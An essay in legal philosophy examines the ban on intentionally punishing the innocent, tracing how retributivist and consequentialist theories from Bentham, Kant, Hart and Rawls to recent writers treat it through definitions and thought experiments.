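# The ban on intentionally punishing the innocent: its place in retributive theory and whether consequentialist justice can do without it

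## Punishment and the two main ways of justifying it

Legal punishment is a burden that a state intentionally imposes, with condemnation, on a supposed offender for a supposed crime. Common forms are prison terms, criminal fines, compulsory community work and, in some countries, execution. Locking people up or taking their money by force would be seriously wrong in almost any other setting, so philosophers have long asked what could permit a state to do these things to its citizens. Most answers are either consequentialist or retributivist. Consequentialists justify punishment by the good it does, chiefly by reducing crime, while retributivists justify it as what wrongdoers deserve. They disagree most sharply over punishing the innocent. Retributivists accept "the prohibition", the rule that no one may intentionally punish a person who is innocent of the wrong in question. Since at least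 the 1940s, critics have objected that consequentialists can forbid such punishment only when its effects happen to be bad.

### What counts as punishment

The definition above follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), which suggests that anyone is unlikely to find a precise one. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher whose essays on punishment still shape much of the debate, gave an older and stricter definition. It has five elements, set out in full in Thomsen's *What is punishment?* (2022). Punishment must involve something normally considered unpleasant. It must be for an offence against legal rules, and it must fall on an actual or supposed offender for that offence. Human beings other than the offender must administer it intentionally, and they must act for an authority set up by the legal system whose rules the offence broke. Many later writers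 add condemnation as a sixth element.

Taxes are burdensome too, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* points out, the burden is incidental. A government that could fund roads and schools at no cost to anyone would have every reason to do so, whereas a prison sentence that burdened nobody would fail in its purpose. The same test separates punishment from its side effects. A judge who jails a mother knows that her children will suffer, but does not jail her in order to make them suffer, and so harms the children without punishing them.

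A parking ticket, unlike a tax, may well be meant to burden the driver, but it does not express condemnation. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets, demotions and failing grades because it expresses a community's censure.

Quarantine is a harder case because it can look exactly like jail to the person confined. American courts let health officials confine people on a scientific standard of proof, and let judicial review come after the confinement has begun. According to the LSU Law Center's *Legal Standards for Public Health Authority*, officials have this latitude only while they aim to prevent future harm; they may not use it to punish. The LSU Law Center's *Punishment versus Prevention* notes that quarantine laws did not count as criminal even where officials used the local jail for quarantine.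 A patient in quarantine may be blameless and lose as much liberty as a thief. That may be wrong, but the ban on intentionally punishing the innocent does not cover it, because nobody has accused the patient of anything.

The word "supposed" matters in the definition because without it, "punishing the innocent" becomes a contradiction in terms. Some philosophers have used that contradiction to defend utilitarian theories of punishment. In *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* (1958), Benn answered critics that utilitarians have a theory of punishment, which by definition responds to a breach of a rule, and not a theory of every technique that involves suffering. Hart called this move the "definitional stop" and thought it evaded the issue. Gardner explains why in *H.L.A. Hart’s Punishment and Responsibility* (2008). Even if logic did rule out punishment without guilt, people would still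 want to know why a state should keep a practice with that peculiar logic when it could instead detain whoever seems dangerous, guilty or not.

Hart's reply seems right. If an official fakes evidence against a man and sends him to prison, calling this by a different name does not settle whether the official may do it. But Benn draws a distinction worth keeping between officials pretending that a person is guilty and officials imposing a hardship without alleging any offence, as when Britain detained members of subversive parties under Defence Regulation 18B. Benn objected to the pretence because it is a lie and because it singles out one innocent person for no relevant reason. He thought detention without accusation might be legitimate in exceptional conditions.

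### One burglary from two sides

A twenty-six-year-old man forces the back door of an empty house, steals a laptop and some jewellery, and leaves fingerprints. The police arrest him within the week, and a court finds him guilty. He has one earlier conviction. Should the judge send him to prison, and what would make that right?

Consequentialism is the view that only consequences make an act, a rule or an institution right or wrong. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, counts one kind of consequence, people's well-being, and sums it over everyone affected, the burglar included. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer who is the central figure in the utilitarian theory of punishment, wrote in 1789 that "all punishment in itself is evil." A year in prison is a loss to the burglar, and something has to outweigh it. (A consequentialist could in principle list deserved suffering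 among the goods to promote, and some retributivists come close to doing so. In debates about punishment, however, the word usually refers to people who, like Bentham, enter all suffering as a cost.)

A fall in crime might outweigh the loss. The man's punishment may discourage others who are tempted to break into houses (general deterrence), and he may himself be unwilling to risk returning to prison (specific deterrence). He cannot burgle anyone while he is inside (incapacitation). Prison may also change what he wants, not merely what he fears (reform).

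These aims can call for different sentences. Deterrence requires a penalty heavy enough to matter but, as Bentham saw, lighter than the penalty for graver crimes, so that a man set on stealing has a reason not to commit robbery instead. Incapacitation requires custody for as long as the burglar remains a threat, which may not be long, because most offenders give up crime by their thirties or forties. Reform requires whatever length and kind of sentence turns out to change him.

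Imprisoning the burglar also harms him and his family and costs taxpayers money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2012 study by the Vera Institute of Justice, an American research organisation, which put the annual cost of prisons in forty US states at $39 billion. Criminologists have found that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the severity of the sentence does. A consequentialist who became convinced that quicker arrests and better locks would prevent as many burglaries as prison does, with less total harm and expense, would have to give up imprisoning burglars.

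In this reasoning, the burglary matters only for its bearing on the future. It is evidence that the man may burgle again, and punishing it lets the court show that the law's threats are real. The American political philosopher John Rawls expressed this utilitarian attitude in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) with the proverb "bygones are bygones."

For a retributivist, the burglary is the reason to punish. The man broke into someone's home, he knew it was wrong, and he deserves to suffer in proportion to how serious his crime was and how much he was to blame. His sentence should be heavier than a shoplifter's and lighter than an armed robber's. The overall severity of punishments must also be defensible. A state that jailed people for jaywalking would treat them unjustly even if it jailed burglars for longer.

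A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) is meant to isolate the idea of desert. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to attack anyone and has enough money to live without crime. The judge could send him to relax on a tropical island, as long as he regularly visits a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering, potential offenders would be deterred, and nobody would ever discover the trick. Many people think this sentence would still be unjust, even though it achieves the deterrence and incapacitation that consequentialists usually want. Fewer would probably think so if the offender were a disabled burglar. A critic can also reply that the reaction reflects a desire for revenge and is no guide to justice.

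Retributivists disagree about why wrongdoers deserve punishment. Some hold that a burglar, for example, has taken an unfair advantage over everyone who exercises the self-restraint the law demands. Others hold that he has earned the community's censure, and that punishment conveys it.

### Desert as a reason and desert as a limit

The retributive position in the burglary case is positive retributivism. Its adherents hold that a wrongdoer's desert is itself a reason to punish, and that nobody may punish the innocent or punish the guilty more than they deserve. The reason to punish is not always decisive. Michael Moore, a leading contemporary defender of the view, says that retributivists are "not monomaniacal" about retribution and accepts that other goods can outweigh the small good of punishing minor wrongs.

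Negative retributivists agree that guilt limits who may be punished and how severely, but deny that it gives a reason to punish. The burglar's guilt makes it permissible to punish him, up to a point, but the judge still needs a further ground for doing so, such as deterrence. Guilt is therefore necessary for just punishment but not sufficient. If imprisoning the burglar would do no good to anyone, a negative retributivist has no reason to imprison him, whereas a positive retributivist has at least one.

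Some philosophers deny that the negative view is a form of retributivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view contains a contradiction when its defenders state it in terms of desert. Saying that the burglar may receive no more punishment than he deserves implies that he deserves some punishment, and that gives a reason to punish him. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying instead that a wrongdoer forfeits the right not to be punished, but then it is hard to explain why a more serious wrong should forfeit more. The encyclopedia recommends calling the position consequentialism with a side constraint. The name makes little difference to the protection of innocent people, since the burglar's law-abiding neighbour has forfeited nothing and deserves no punishment.

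A constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to a person even when crossing it would bring better results. If jailing an innocent woman is only a harm to be weighed against benefits, however serious that harm is, then a big enough benefit to other people outweighs it, and the official who jails her has made no moral mistake. A constraint against jailing her means that the official may have no right to proceed even after calculating the benefits perfectly. Rawls describes retributivists as wanting to amend the utilitarian standard in this way, so that society seeks the greatest benefit "subject to the constraint that no one's rights may be violated." A constraint need not be absolute, and some people who accept one would let it give way to prevent a catastrophe, but it would not be a constraint if any net gain in welfare were enough to override it.

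### Hart's three questions

A person can therefore favour punishment for its effects and still refuse to let effects decide who suffers it. Philosophers call this a mixed theory. It looks less like an evasive compromise once we divide the question "what justifies punishment?" into three, as Hart did: why have an institution of punishment at all, who may be punished, and how severely? Hart called the answer to the first the institution's "general justifying aim" and treated the second as a matter of distribution. One principle might answer all three questions, but it need not.

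Rawls imagines a boy asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. Had the boy asked why people put other people in jail, the father might have said that otherwise nobody could sleep at night. The first answer justifies punishment by what J did, as a judge must, and the second by the effects of having prisons, as a legislator should. Benn similarly argued that retributivists are strongest when explaining why a particular man is on trial, that utilitarians are strongest when explaining why there are courts and prisons, and that each side gets into difficulty by using one answer for both questions.

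Hart gave a forward-looking answer to the first question and a separate principle of justice in answer to the second. He thought the separation was clearest under wicked laws. Suppose a regime like Nazi Germany makes it a crime to help sick or destitute people of some racial group. Nobody who breaks such a law deserves to suffer for it. Yet Hart argued, in a passage reproduced in Pomona College course notes, that if the regime also punished people who had not broken the law, this would be "a further special iniquity", while a regime that punished only offenders would show some residual respect for justice. If he is right, restricting punishment to offenders has a value that does not depend on the aim of making the wicked suffer.

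### Two senses of leaving the prohibition out

The prohibition belongs to Hart's second question. People who ask whether consequentialists can omit it may be asking about a theory's basic principles or about the working rules of a legal system, which police, prosecutors and judges have to follow. Utilitarians have one basic principle, to promote well-being, and it does not include a ban on punishing the innocent.

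Bentham omitted the prohibition in the first sense but kept it in the second. Rawls notes that, for Bentham, every provision of the criminal law that punishes an offence has a counterpart whose object is "the preservation of innocence". Bentham's example is a rule that forbids a judge to have a thief hanged without due conviction and sentence. Bentham wanted such rules for their effects, but a judge who followed them would not be weighing effects. A state can also do the reverse, if its leaders declare that only the guilty deserve punishment while its police imprison whoever it suits them to imprison.

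So we need to ask whether a theory of punishment can do without the prohibition as a basic principle, and whether a legal system can do without it as a working rule. Even far-fetched imaginary cases bear on the first question, because a theory's basic principles are supposed to hold in any circumstances. One conceivable case in which the theory recommends jailing an innocent person is enough to show that it permits punishing the innocent. The second question depends on evidence about how officials behave when they have the power to punish people they know to be innocent, how the public responds, and whether such punishment reduces crime.

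The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theoretical difficulty as a dilemma. If consequentialists ban punishing the innocent because of its effects, the ban appears to last only as long as those effects are bad. If they keep the ban whatever the effects, they seem to be relying on something else, which would make their theory a mixed one. Many consequentialists accept the first alternative and argue that, in any court likely to exist, officials will do best to treat the ban as if it had no exceptions. Their critics answer that even if officials never made an exception, the ban would rest on the wrong reason, since jailing an innocent woman is wrong because it is unjust to her, whatever the effects on everyone else.

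## What the prohibition says

In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on retributive justice, the legal philosopher Alec Walen defined the retributive view by three principles. Under the third, it is "morally impermissible intentionally to punish the innocent" or to punish wrongdoers out of proportion to what they did. When Walen and Leora Dahan-Katz revised the entry in November 2026, they removed the words "intentionally" and "innocent" from this principle. It now rules out punishment "in the absence of desert" or beyond what is proportional to the wrong.

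The new wording is mostly broader. If a court convicts the wrong woman after a fair trial in which everyone acted in good faith, nobody has breached the 2020 principle. Read literally, the 2026 principle condemns the result, because she did not deserve her sentence. In one respect the new wording may be narrower. If the police frame a man for a robbery, and he got away with an equally serious one years before, he may well end up with no more punishment than he deserves overall. A retributivist can reply that punishment has to respond to the particular wrong for which the court imposes it, but that is a further claim. The prohibition covers him without that claim, because he is innocent of the robbery for which the court punishes him.

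The prohibition leaves out the other half of Walen's principle, the ban on excessive punishment. The two bans are closely related, since a shoplifter serving twenty years is, for most of that time, in much the same position as someone who has done nothing. But calling a sentence excessive requires a scale of deserved penalties, and retributivists have not agreed on one. We can tell without a scale that a man who was in another town on the night of a burglary deserves no punishment for it.

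### Innocent in which sense?

The man in the other town is innocent in three senses: he did not do it (factual innocence), he broke no law (legal innocence), and he is not to blame for anything (moral innocence). The three usually occur together, but a person can be morally innocent and still have done what the law forbids. The 2026 entry gives the examples of someone who takes another person's computer, honestly and reasonably believing it is his own, and someone who takes it because a villain will otherwise break his child's legs.

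The law usually excuses such people, but not always under strict liability, where the prosecution can win a conviction without proving fault. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a seventeen-year-old after checking an expertly forged passport is guilty in law if the offence is strict, although nobody could reasonably blame him. Hanna (2019), in *The Nature of Punishment Revisited*, points out that strict liability makes it possible to punish people whom we know not to be culpable, though he adds that many people convicted of such offences are culpable. Benn was less troubled by a similar case, in which a man breaks an import regulation because he has not found out that it exists. Benn would call him imprudent and not immoral, but would not think him "an injured innocent". Unlike the shopkeeper, however, the importer did not check, though he could have looked up the rule.

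If moral innocence is enough to bring someone under the prohibition, then the shopkeeper's conviction violates it, and so does a good deal of ordinary law enforcement. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that he was punished. The 2026 entry describes Walen's proposal to separate criminal law proper, which censures culpable wrongdoing, from what he calls "penal law". Penalties under penal law would carry no censure and would rest on the idea that people can fairly forfeit their right not to suffer them. The shopkeeper's fine would then resemble a parking ticket. This is a decent answer for fines, but it is much harder to accept for a prison sentence, which the man's neighbours and employer will take as condemnation whatever the legislature intended.

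Some retributivists come close to saying that the prohibition protects only people who have broken no law. *On Retribution* describes a view on which the guilty are those who have wilfully disobeyed an authority, and their defiance justifies punishing them. But if the prohibition protected only people who have broken no law, a legislature could get round it by, for example, making it a crime to have a brother who deserted from the army. Walen's 2020 entry, following the British philosopher J. D. Mabbott, calls it a confusion to think that one is "punishing" people for facts over which they had no control. That may be right, but people convicted under such a law would still be imprisoned for something they could not control.

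An unjust law raises a different problem, because the person who breaks it does have a choice. A woman who hides a refugee, knowing that this is a crime, is guilty in law but has done nothing wrong. Benn thought that a judge who stays in office has a duty to enforce even a law he disapproves of, and that our complaint should be with the law. He argued that a utilitarian has grounds for that complaint, since a harmful law cannot justify the further harm of punishing people who break it.

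Rawls tried to show that, under the laws a utilitarian would approve, legal guilt also involves moral guilt. Such laws forbid acts that would spread "terror and alarm" if society tolerated them, so retributivists could hardly deny that those acts are wrong. This argument is persuasive for burglary but not very persuasive for breaches of import regulations.

Moral innocence does not make the other kinds of innocence redundant either. Suppose the regime jails both the woman who hid the refugee and her neighbour, who hid nobody. Both are morally innocent. But Hart's remark about Nazi law in the Pomona College notes was that punishing people who had not even broken that law would be a further iniquity. This implies that jailing the neighbour is an additional injustice, because the regime did not follow even its own bad rules.

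Other people have behaved badly but broken no law, such as a man who wrecks a friend's marriage by lying. Most theorists of desert hold that a state may punish only violations of law, and that it may not pass the law after the act. A demanding version of the prohibition would therefore protect anyone who is innocent in any of the three senses. Benn quotes a philosopher of the time, C. W. K. Mundle, who took retributivism to require both a legal and a moral offence. Weaker versions leave out the shopkeeper or the woman with the refugee. All versions protect people who did not do what they are accused of, and most of the dispute with consequentialists is about them.

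Philosophers disagree about why it seems wrong to punish someone who has not yet committed a crime but certainly will. Suppose the police know that a man will burgle a house on Friday and that they will never catch him afterwards, so they lock him up from Monday to Thursday as his punishment. Christopher New suggested in 1992 that we may resist punishing people in advance because we doubt that the crime will happen, and not because we have a moral objection. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the objection is moral, because the man can still decide not to commit the crime until he acts, and punishing him beforehand fails to respect him as someone who can make that decision.

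Gardner describes guilt as a relation between a wrongdoer and a wrong already committed. If that is right, the future burglar is innocent on Monday and the prohibition protects him. The case is far-fetched, but it distinguishes the prohibition from the simpler idea that people's suffering should match their wrongdoing over a lifetime. Someone who held only the simpler idea would have no reason to care whether the burglar was imprisoned before or after the burglary.

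### Aiming, knowing and risking

The sensible reading of the prohibition is that an official breaks it by intending to punish someone while knowing that the person did not commit the wrong. A police chief who frames a drifter to close a murder case breaks it because he knows the drifter is innocent, even though he would rather have found the murderer. If "intentionally" meant punishing people *because* they are innocent, the prohibition would forbid almost nothing, since hardly anyone wants to do that.

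Jurors who honestly convict the wrong man do not know that he is innocent, though they do know that any court that convicts people must sometimes make mistakes. Walen's 2020 entry accepts that such a mistake wrongs the innocent person, but argues that those who punish him act permissibly if they have met the right standard of proof, because rules about what is permissible have to guide people who cannot know all the facts.

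A prosecutor who suspects that the defendant is innocent, and deliberately avoids reading the file that would settle the question, falls between the police chief and the jurors. He does not aim to punish an innocent man and, strictly speaking, does not know that he is doing so. Criminal courts often treat this kind of deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a defendant relies on it, and it would be odd to treat the prosecutor more leniently. But if he has read everything and thinks the defendant is about as likely to be innocent as guilty, the prohibition does not cover his case, and only a rule about standards of proof can.

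Intention also separates punishing someone from harming him as a side effect, as when a judge sends a mother to prison and her children suffer. If the children were happy living with their grandmother, the judge would be relieved, and the sentence would still serve its purpose. But officials who jail a dissident's ten-year-old son to hurt the father need the boy to suffer. Their plan would fail if the boy enjoyed himself in custody or if his father never heard about it.

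The jailed boy does not fit the usual definition of punishment, though, since nobody supposes that he has committed an offence. Hart allowed for such cases, which he called "sub-standard or secondary". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include the punishment of people who neither are offenders nor are supposed to be. Gardner similarly says that punishment must be *for* a wrong but need not fall on whoever committed it, and that history is full of vicarious and collective punishments. The prohibition has to cover these secondary cases. Otherwise a government could comply with it by not accusing its victims of anything. The prohibition does not cover quarantine or wartime internment, because officials do not impose them for a wrong.

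Some critics object that retributivists use the distinction between intended harms and side effects to avoid justifying the suffering of prisoners' families, by defining it as something other than punishment. Walen answers that both kinds of harm need a justification, but different ones.

A utilitarian has no basic reason to distinguish harm that an official intends from harm that the official only foresees. A year of misery for a child counts the same either way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal punishment lists burdens on families among the harms that consequentialists have to consider. This view has some merit, because prisoners' children suffer in large numbers and the prohibition does not protect them. But a utilitarian also has no objection in principle to causing their misery deliberately if enough good would follow.

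A narrower dispute is over what the punisher must intend. Hanna holds that one person punishes another only if she aims to harm him. Bill Wringe, who has long debated Hanna on this, thinks it is enough that an authority has a suitable message to convey and responds to wrongdoing with treatment that would harm most people. Hanna imagines a judge who must sentence a thief and satisfy an angry public, but does not want to hurt the thief. She orders him to do community service that only the two of them know he loves and was already planning to do. Hanna concludes that the judge has not punished him.

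If so, an official could convict an innocent woman of theft and secretly arrange a sentence she would enjoy, without violating the letter of the prohibition. That would still be a serious wrong, but it would be closer to slander. Real prisons would rarely allow this. In Hanna's account, someone who intends to make a person suffer, or to take away her happiness, intends to harm her, whatever he believes about harm.

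### The argument from definition

Before Benn, Anthony Quinton argued in *On Punishment* (1954) that punishment by definition excludes the innocent. Quinton's version of the argument is the best known, and Benn quotes the paper. Quinton concluded that the retributive thesis is "not a moral doctrine, but an account of the meaning of the word". If so, critics who accuse utilitarians of being willing to punish innocent people are misusing the word "punish".

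This is doubtful as an account of English, since we say without any sense of paradox that a court punished a man for a crime he did not commit. Antony Flew, whose criteria Hart adopted, was more cautious than Quinton. In *The Justification of Punishment*, published the same year, Flew (1954) called "punishment" a vague term, with no sharp line at which we must stop using it. Rawls allowed for mistakes, but wrote in a footnote to his account of the utilitarian view that deliberate "punishment" of the innocent "necessarily involves fraud". On this view, punishing someone includes claiming that he is guilty, so an official who knows he is innocent is lying.

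The footnote applies to the police chief who frames the drifter, but not to officials who announce that they are jailing a boy for what his father did, since they deceive nobody. Even if fraud were the whole objection, a utilitarian would still have to explain why officials may not commit a useful fraud.

Rawls saw this, and said the real question is whether utilitarian arguments commit their users to making innocent people suffer for the good of society, "whether or not one calls this punishment". Hart's complaint about the "definitional stop" is essentially the same. Susan Dimock, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, prefers to say that a penal system can "victimize" the innocent but cannot punish them. That wording leaves open whether officials may victimise the innocent when doing so would reduce crime.

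Hanna describes a case in which the authorities of a small town are convinced that a defendant is guilty, but the law allows only a mild sentence. They solicit false testimony about his sanity and have him committed to a psychiatric institution indefinitely. He is officially a patient, but it seems clear that they are punishing him. If officials can punish someone while calling it treatment, then whether a ban on punishing the innocent applies has to depend on what they are doing and why, not on what they call it.

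Mirzaeighazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, argues that Hart's objection does not work against definitions of punishment that use moral concepts, and that we need not remove those concepts from the definition. If he is right, and a full account of punishment has to mention morality, a state that jails innocent people might not really be punishing them. But that would not show that a utilitarian has any reason to stop the state from jailing them, so it would not answer the charge against utilitarianism.

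### What a substitute would have to match

Many consequentialists offer their own rules against punishing innocent people. Such a rule is comparable to the retributive ban only if it covers the same cases, holds as firmly when circumstances change, and rests on the same kind of reason.

A rule against punishing the innocent must cover the right cases, hold firm under pressure and rest on the right reason. It fails the first test if it forbids framing strangers but lets the state jail a man because his brother deserted. It fails the second if officials would drop it as soon as a study showed that jailing a few innocent people cut crime. It fails the third if the only objection to jailing an innocent woman is that the news would frighten the public, because that objection leaves out what was done to her.

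Hart distinguished the last two tests, which are easy to confuse because a rule that rests on effects will usually allow exceptions when the effects change. As Gardner explains, critics usually object that Rawls's utilitarian defence of the rule allows exceptions in extreme cases. Hart did not share this objection, since he thought extreme circumstances could sometimes override the rule. He objected instead to the utilitarian account of what happens when they do. On that account, an official who justifiably punishes an innocent man has given up some well-being to get more of it, and has no more to regret than someone who trades a small pot of yoghurt for a large pot of the same yoghurt. Hart thought the official had sacrificed something different in kind from what was gained.

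Gardner is not convinced. He argues that a rule can itself be a reason for action, so an official who breaks one has failed to do something he had reason to do and can sensibly regret it, even if the rule and the exception both served well-being in the end. If Gardner is right, a utilitarian official could feel the same regret as a retributivist one. The only difference would be that the utilitarian regretted breaking a valuable rule, while the retributivist regretted what he had done to the man.

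## Why retributivists hold the prohibition

A retributivist who thinks that jailing an innocent man wrongs him has to explain why. The claim that guilty people deserve punishment is not enough, because it leaves open how officials may treat everyone else. Similarly, a theatre sign that reads "Ticket holders may enter" leaves open whether people without tickets may enter too.

Adding that innocent people do not deserve punishment removes one reason for punishing them but does not give a reason against it. What someone deserves does not always determine what others may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from David Dolinko, a critic of retributivism, in which a father leaves almost everything to his reprobate son and a pittance to the son who loved him. The loving son may well deserve half the estate, yet nobody may take property from his brother and give it to him.

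A retributivist can go further and say that undeserved suffering is bad in itself, while deserved suffering is good. Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence lost*, follows the legal philosopher Victor Tadros in arguing that even this does not, on its own, set tight limits on punishing the innocent. It is a claim about which outcomes are better, so something good elsewhere may still outweigh one innocent person's suffering. A retributivist who relies on this claim alone can offer that person no more protection than a supporter of deterrence can.

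Michael Moore makes the prohibition part of retributivism by definition. He describes culpability as both a sufficient and a necessary condition of liability to punishment, and the prohibition comes entirely from the claim that culpability is necessary. The arguments for including that claim start from quite different ideas about what is wrong with punishing an innocent person.

### Using people and forfeiting rights

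In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that nobody may treat a person "merely as a means to the purposes of another". Officials seem to do exactly that if they jail a woman they know to be innocent in order to frighten potential thieves. They may not jail her, because nothing she has done or agreed to entitles them to use her suffering this way.

Kant thought the burglar's case was different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed a state to punish with an eye to the benefits as long as it punished only people found guilty. He also held that punishment should equal the crime, telling the wrongdoer that "whatever undeserved evil you inflict upon another" you inflict on yourself. Someone who has inflicted no such evil has nothing coming back to her. (Some commentators deny that Kant was a pure retributivist, but he clearly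 made guilt a condition of punishment.)

But a deterrent sentence uses the burglar too. If officials wrong the innocent woman by using her suffering as a means, it is not obvious why they do not also wrong him. One can answer that he deserves to suffer or has lost a right, but then desert or the lost right explains the difference between them, rather than the rule against using people. The rule also misses some violations of the prohibition. A judge who jails a traitor's son because he believes that guilt runs in families is not using the son for anything, since he thinks he is giving the son what he deserves.

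The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman offers a principle that would separate the burglar from the woman. Everyone begins with a right not to be punished, and people forfeit this right by doing wrong. The burglar has lost the right, but the woman has done no wrong, so she still has it and officials who punish her violate it. As Tomlin reports, Wellman thinks forfeiture is enough to make punishment permissible, whatever the punisher's reason.

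Antony Duff, the best-known defender of the view that punishment is a form of moral communication, thinks that a state must keep treating the people it punishes as fellow citizens. In his paper *In Defence of One Type of Retributivism*, he finds it implausible that an offender could lose his basic claim to respect as an autonomous and responsible agent, even by committing a serious crime. A forfeiture theorist can reply that an offender loses only the right not to be punished and keeps his other claims to respect.

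That reply seems adequate, but forfeiture has two further problems as a basis for the prohibition. The first is coverage, because to protect the man who got away with one robbery and was framed for another, a forfeiture theorist has to say that each wrong forfeits only the right not to be punished for that wrong. The second is that the argument may not explain much. On this view, the innocent woman has a right that only wrongdoing can remove. If she has it because punishing people who have done nothing is wrong, the argument is circular.

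### Fairness and censure

In 1968 Herbert Morris, another American philosopher, defended punishment as a way to keep the sharing of burdens fair. The criminal law makes everyone safer, but only because most people accept the burden of restraining themselves. A thief keeps the safety and drops the burden, and so "gains an advantage which others, who have restrained themselves, do not possess." Punishment takes that advantage away. An innocent woman has carried her share of the burden and has no unfair advantage to lose. If the state jails her, it leaves her worse off than others who obeyed the law, which is the kind of unfairness punishment is supposed to correct.

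Most critics of the fair-play theory have attacked what it implies about the guilty. Someone who kills in a moment of rage may have gained nothing that other people want. A fraudster may gain a much greater advantage than a violent attacker, though we usually think violence is the worse crime. Richard Dagger, a longtime defender of the theory, argues that fairness requires punishments to be proportionate. But proportionality does not answer the most serious objection, that a rapist's wrong lies in what he did to his victim, not in his having enjoyed a freedom that other people gave up.

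A similar complaint applies to explaining the prohibition by the fair distribution of burdens. If a court knowingly jails an innocent woman for ten years, she has carried more than her share of society's burdens, but that is a strange description of what the court did to her. Suppose the government later paid her enough to leave her no worse off than her neighbours. The distribution would be fair again, yet most of us would still think that the court had no right to jail her.

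The theory also gives less guidance in an unjust society. Jeffrie Murphy, one of its first proponents, concluded in 1973 that existing states had no right to punish anyone without radical reform, because they did not distribute benefits and burdens fairly. If so, an unjust state wrongs both the burglar and the woman who did nothing when it punishes them, and a fair-play theorist needs to explain why it wrongs her more.

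The argument from censure looks more promising, because it is about what officials do to the person they punish. Metz (2000), in *Censure Theory and Intuitions about Punishment*, defines censure as an expression of disapproval of someone for a wrong she is perceived to have done. If punishment expresses censure, officials who punish a woman for a theft they know she did not commit are stating a falsehood about her in the community's name, which is close to what Rawls meant by fraud. Metz adds that censure need not inform anybody of anything. A family might meet once a year to spit on the grave of the man who killed their relative, even though they all know what the others think of him. On this view, officials who condemn an innocent person state a falsehood about her even if nobody hears it.

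But a newspaper could print the same falsehood about her, and we would not think that as bad as imprisoning her. Jean Hampton held that a crime conveys a false message that the victim is worth less than the offender, and that punishment corrects it. Critics reply that the wrong of rape is the rape and not the message. An innocent prisoner could likewise say that the wrong done to her is the imprisonment and not the message it sends.

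Duff has to explain why the state should use prison or community service when it could express censure in words. He imagines a pickpocket whose whole punishment is a sign stuck to his bathroom mirror saying that he stole from his fellow citizens. The sign would hurt him only if the condemnation did. Duff thinks that a more burdensome punishment, unlike the sign, can keep the offender's attention on what he did, in the hope that he will repent and begin to reform. It can also serve as an apology weightier than words, through which he can be reconciled with the people he wronged.

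This suggests a better argument for the prohibition than the one about falsehood. Each of Duff's aims presupposes that the person punished has done wrong. Officials who know a woman is innocent cannot honestly try to get her to repent of a theft she did not commit, or to apologise to someone she never harmed. They may be using her to communicate with other people, but they are not trying to communicate with her.

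The argument is strongest, however, for the kind of punishment Duff would like to see. He says it would be absurd to claim that many existing punishments, especially imprisonment, aim at repentance and reconciliation, and he adds that they often amount to bullying. In a prison that does not try to bring even the guilty to repentance, the main remaining difference between an innocent prisoner and a guilty one may be that the innocent prisoner's condemnation is false.

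Censure theorists also need to avoid repeating the mistake about desert. *Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell 2025) describes a possible view on which punishment has expressive value only when the person punished is guilty. On that view alone, punishing an innocent woman lacks one good feature, and some other benefit could make up for it. To rule this out, we need the further premise that a state may not falsely condemn a citizen even when the results would be good. That premise is plausible, but it is already a constraint on pursuing good results.

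### Deserved punishment as a goal

Moore is best known for claiming that it is intrinsically good for the guilty to receive their just deserts. If this is good, it is natural to want more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Moore and the legal theorist Mitchell Berman, says that most retributivists would let one deserving person go unpunished if this made it possible to punish two others who deserved it equally. Prosecutors regularly make such trades in plea bargains.

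Suppose that a gang's bookkeeper offers prosecutors the evidence to convict thirty murderers who would otherwise go free. His condition is that they first convict an innocent business rival of his, who will spend a year in prison. Someone who treats deserved punishment as a good to be maximised must weigh thirty long, deserved sentences against one undeserved year. On this view, the prosecutors should jail the rival unless the undeserved year counts for an enormous amount. Giving it that much weight only postpones the problem, since the bookkeeper might have evidence against three hundred murderers.

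The problem would arise even without any concern for punishing the guilty. Suppose an official's only goal is to have as few innocent people in prison as possible. Given that goal, he ought to jail one innocent person whenever doing so would keep two others out. Someone who accepts a constraint thinks instead that he must not jail an innocent person himself, even to stop others from jailing two.

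Moore is not committed to jailing the rival, because he also holds that culpability is necessary for punishment. But he cannot derive that condition from the value of deserved punishment alone. Berman distinguishes two versions of the claim that deserved punishment is valuable, and neither rules out jailing the rival. On the first, it is good that wrongdoers suffer, and punishment is a tool for bringing this about, much as it is a tool for deterrence on a consequentialist view. On the second, punishing wrongdoers is good in itself, so punishment is not a tool, but a state could still try to get more of it.

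Other retributivists say that the state has a duty to punish the guilty whether or not their suffering is good, which avoids the awkward claim that anyone's suffering is good. But a duty to punish the guilty does not entail a ban on punishing the innocent, just as a doctor's duty to treat the sick does not entail that she must leave the healthy alone.

### How strict is the ban?

Kant's ban allowed no exceptions. He rejected the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, although his example involved a guilty man, a criminal sentenced to death who might be offered his life if he agreed to dangerous medical experiments. Kant thought a court should refuse, because justice is no longer justice if it can be traded for a benefit. If public benefit cannot justify giving a murderer a lighter sentence, it can hardly justify convicting someone who has done nothing.

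Tomlin describes a case that makes this position hard to accept. A group that hates a woman named Ruth threatens a terrorist attack with huge loss of life unless the government imprisons her for one month. Everyone involved knows that she is innocent. Tomlin thinks that jailing her could be justified, and I suspect few people would let hundreds die to spare her the month. He suggests a "moderate" ban, under which officials may punish an innocent person only in extreme circumstances, when the good vastly outweighs the harm to her.

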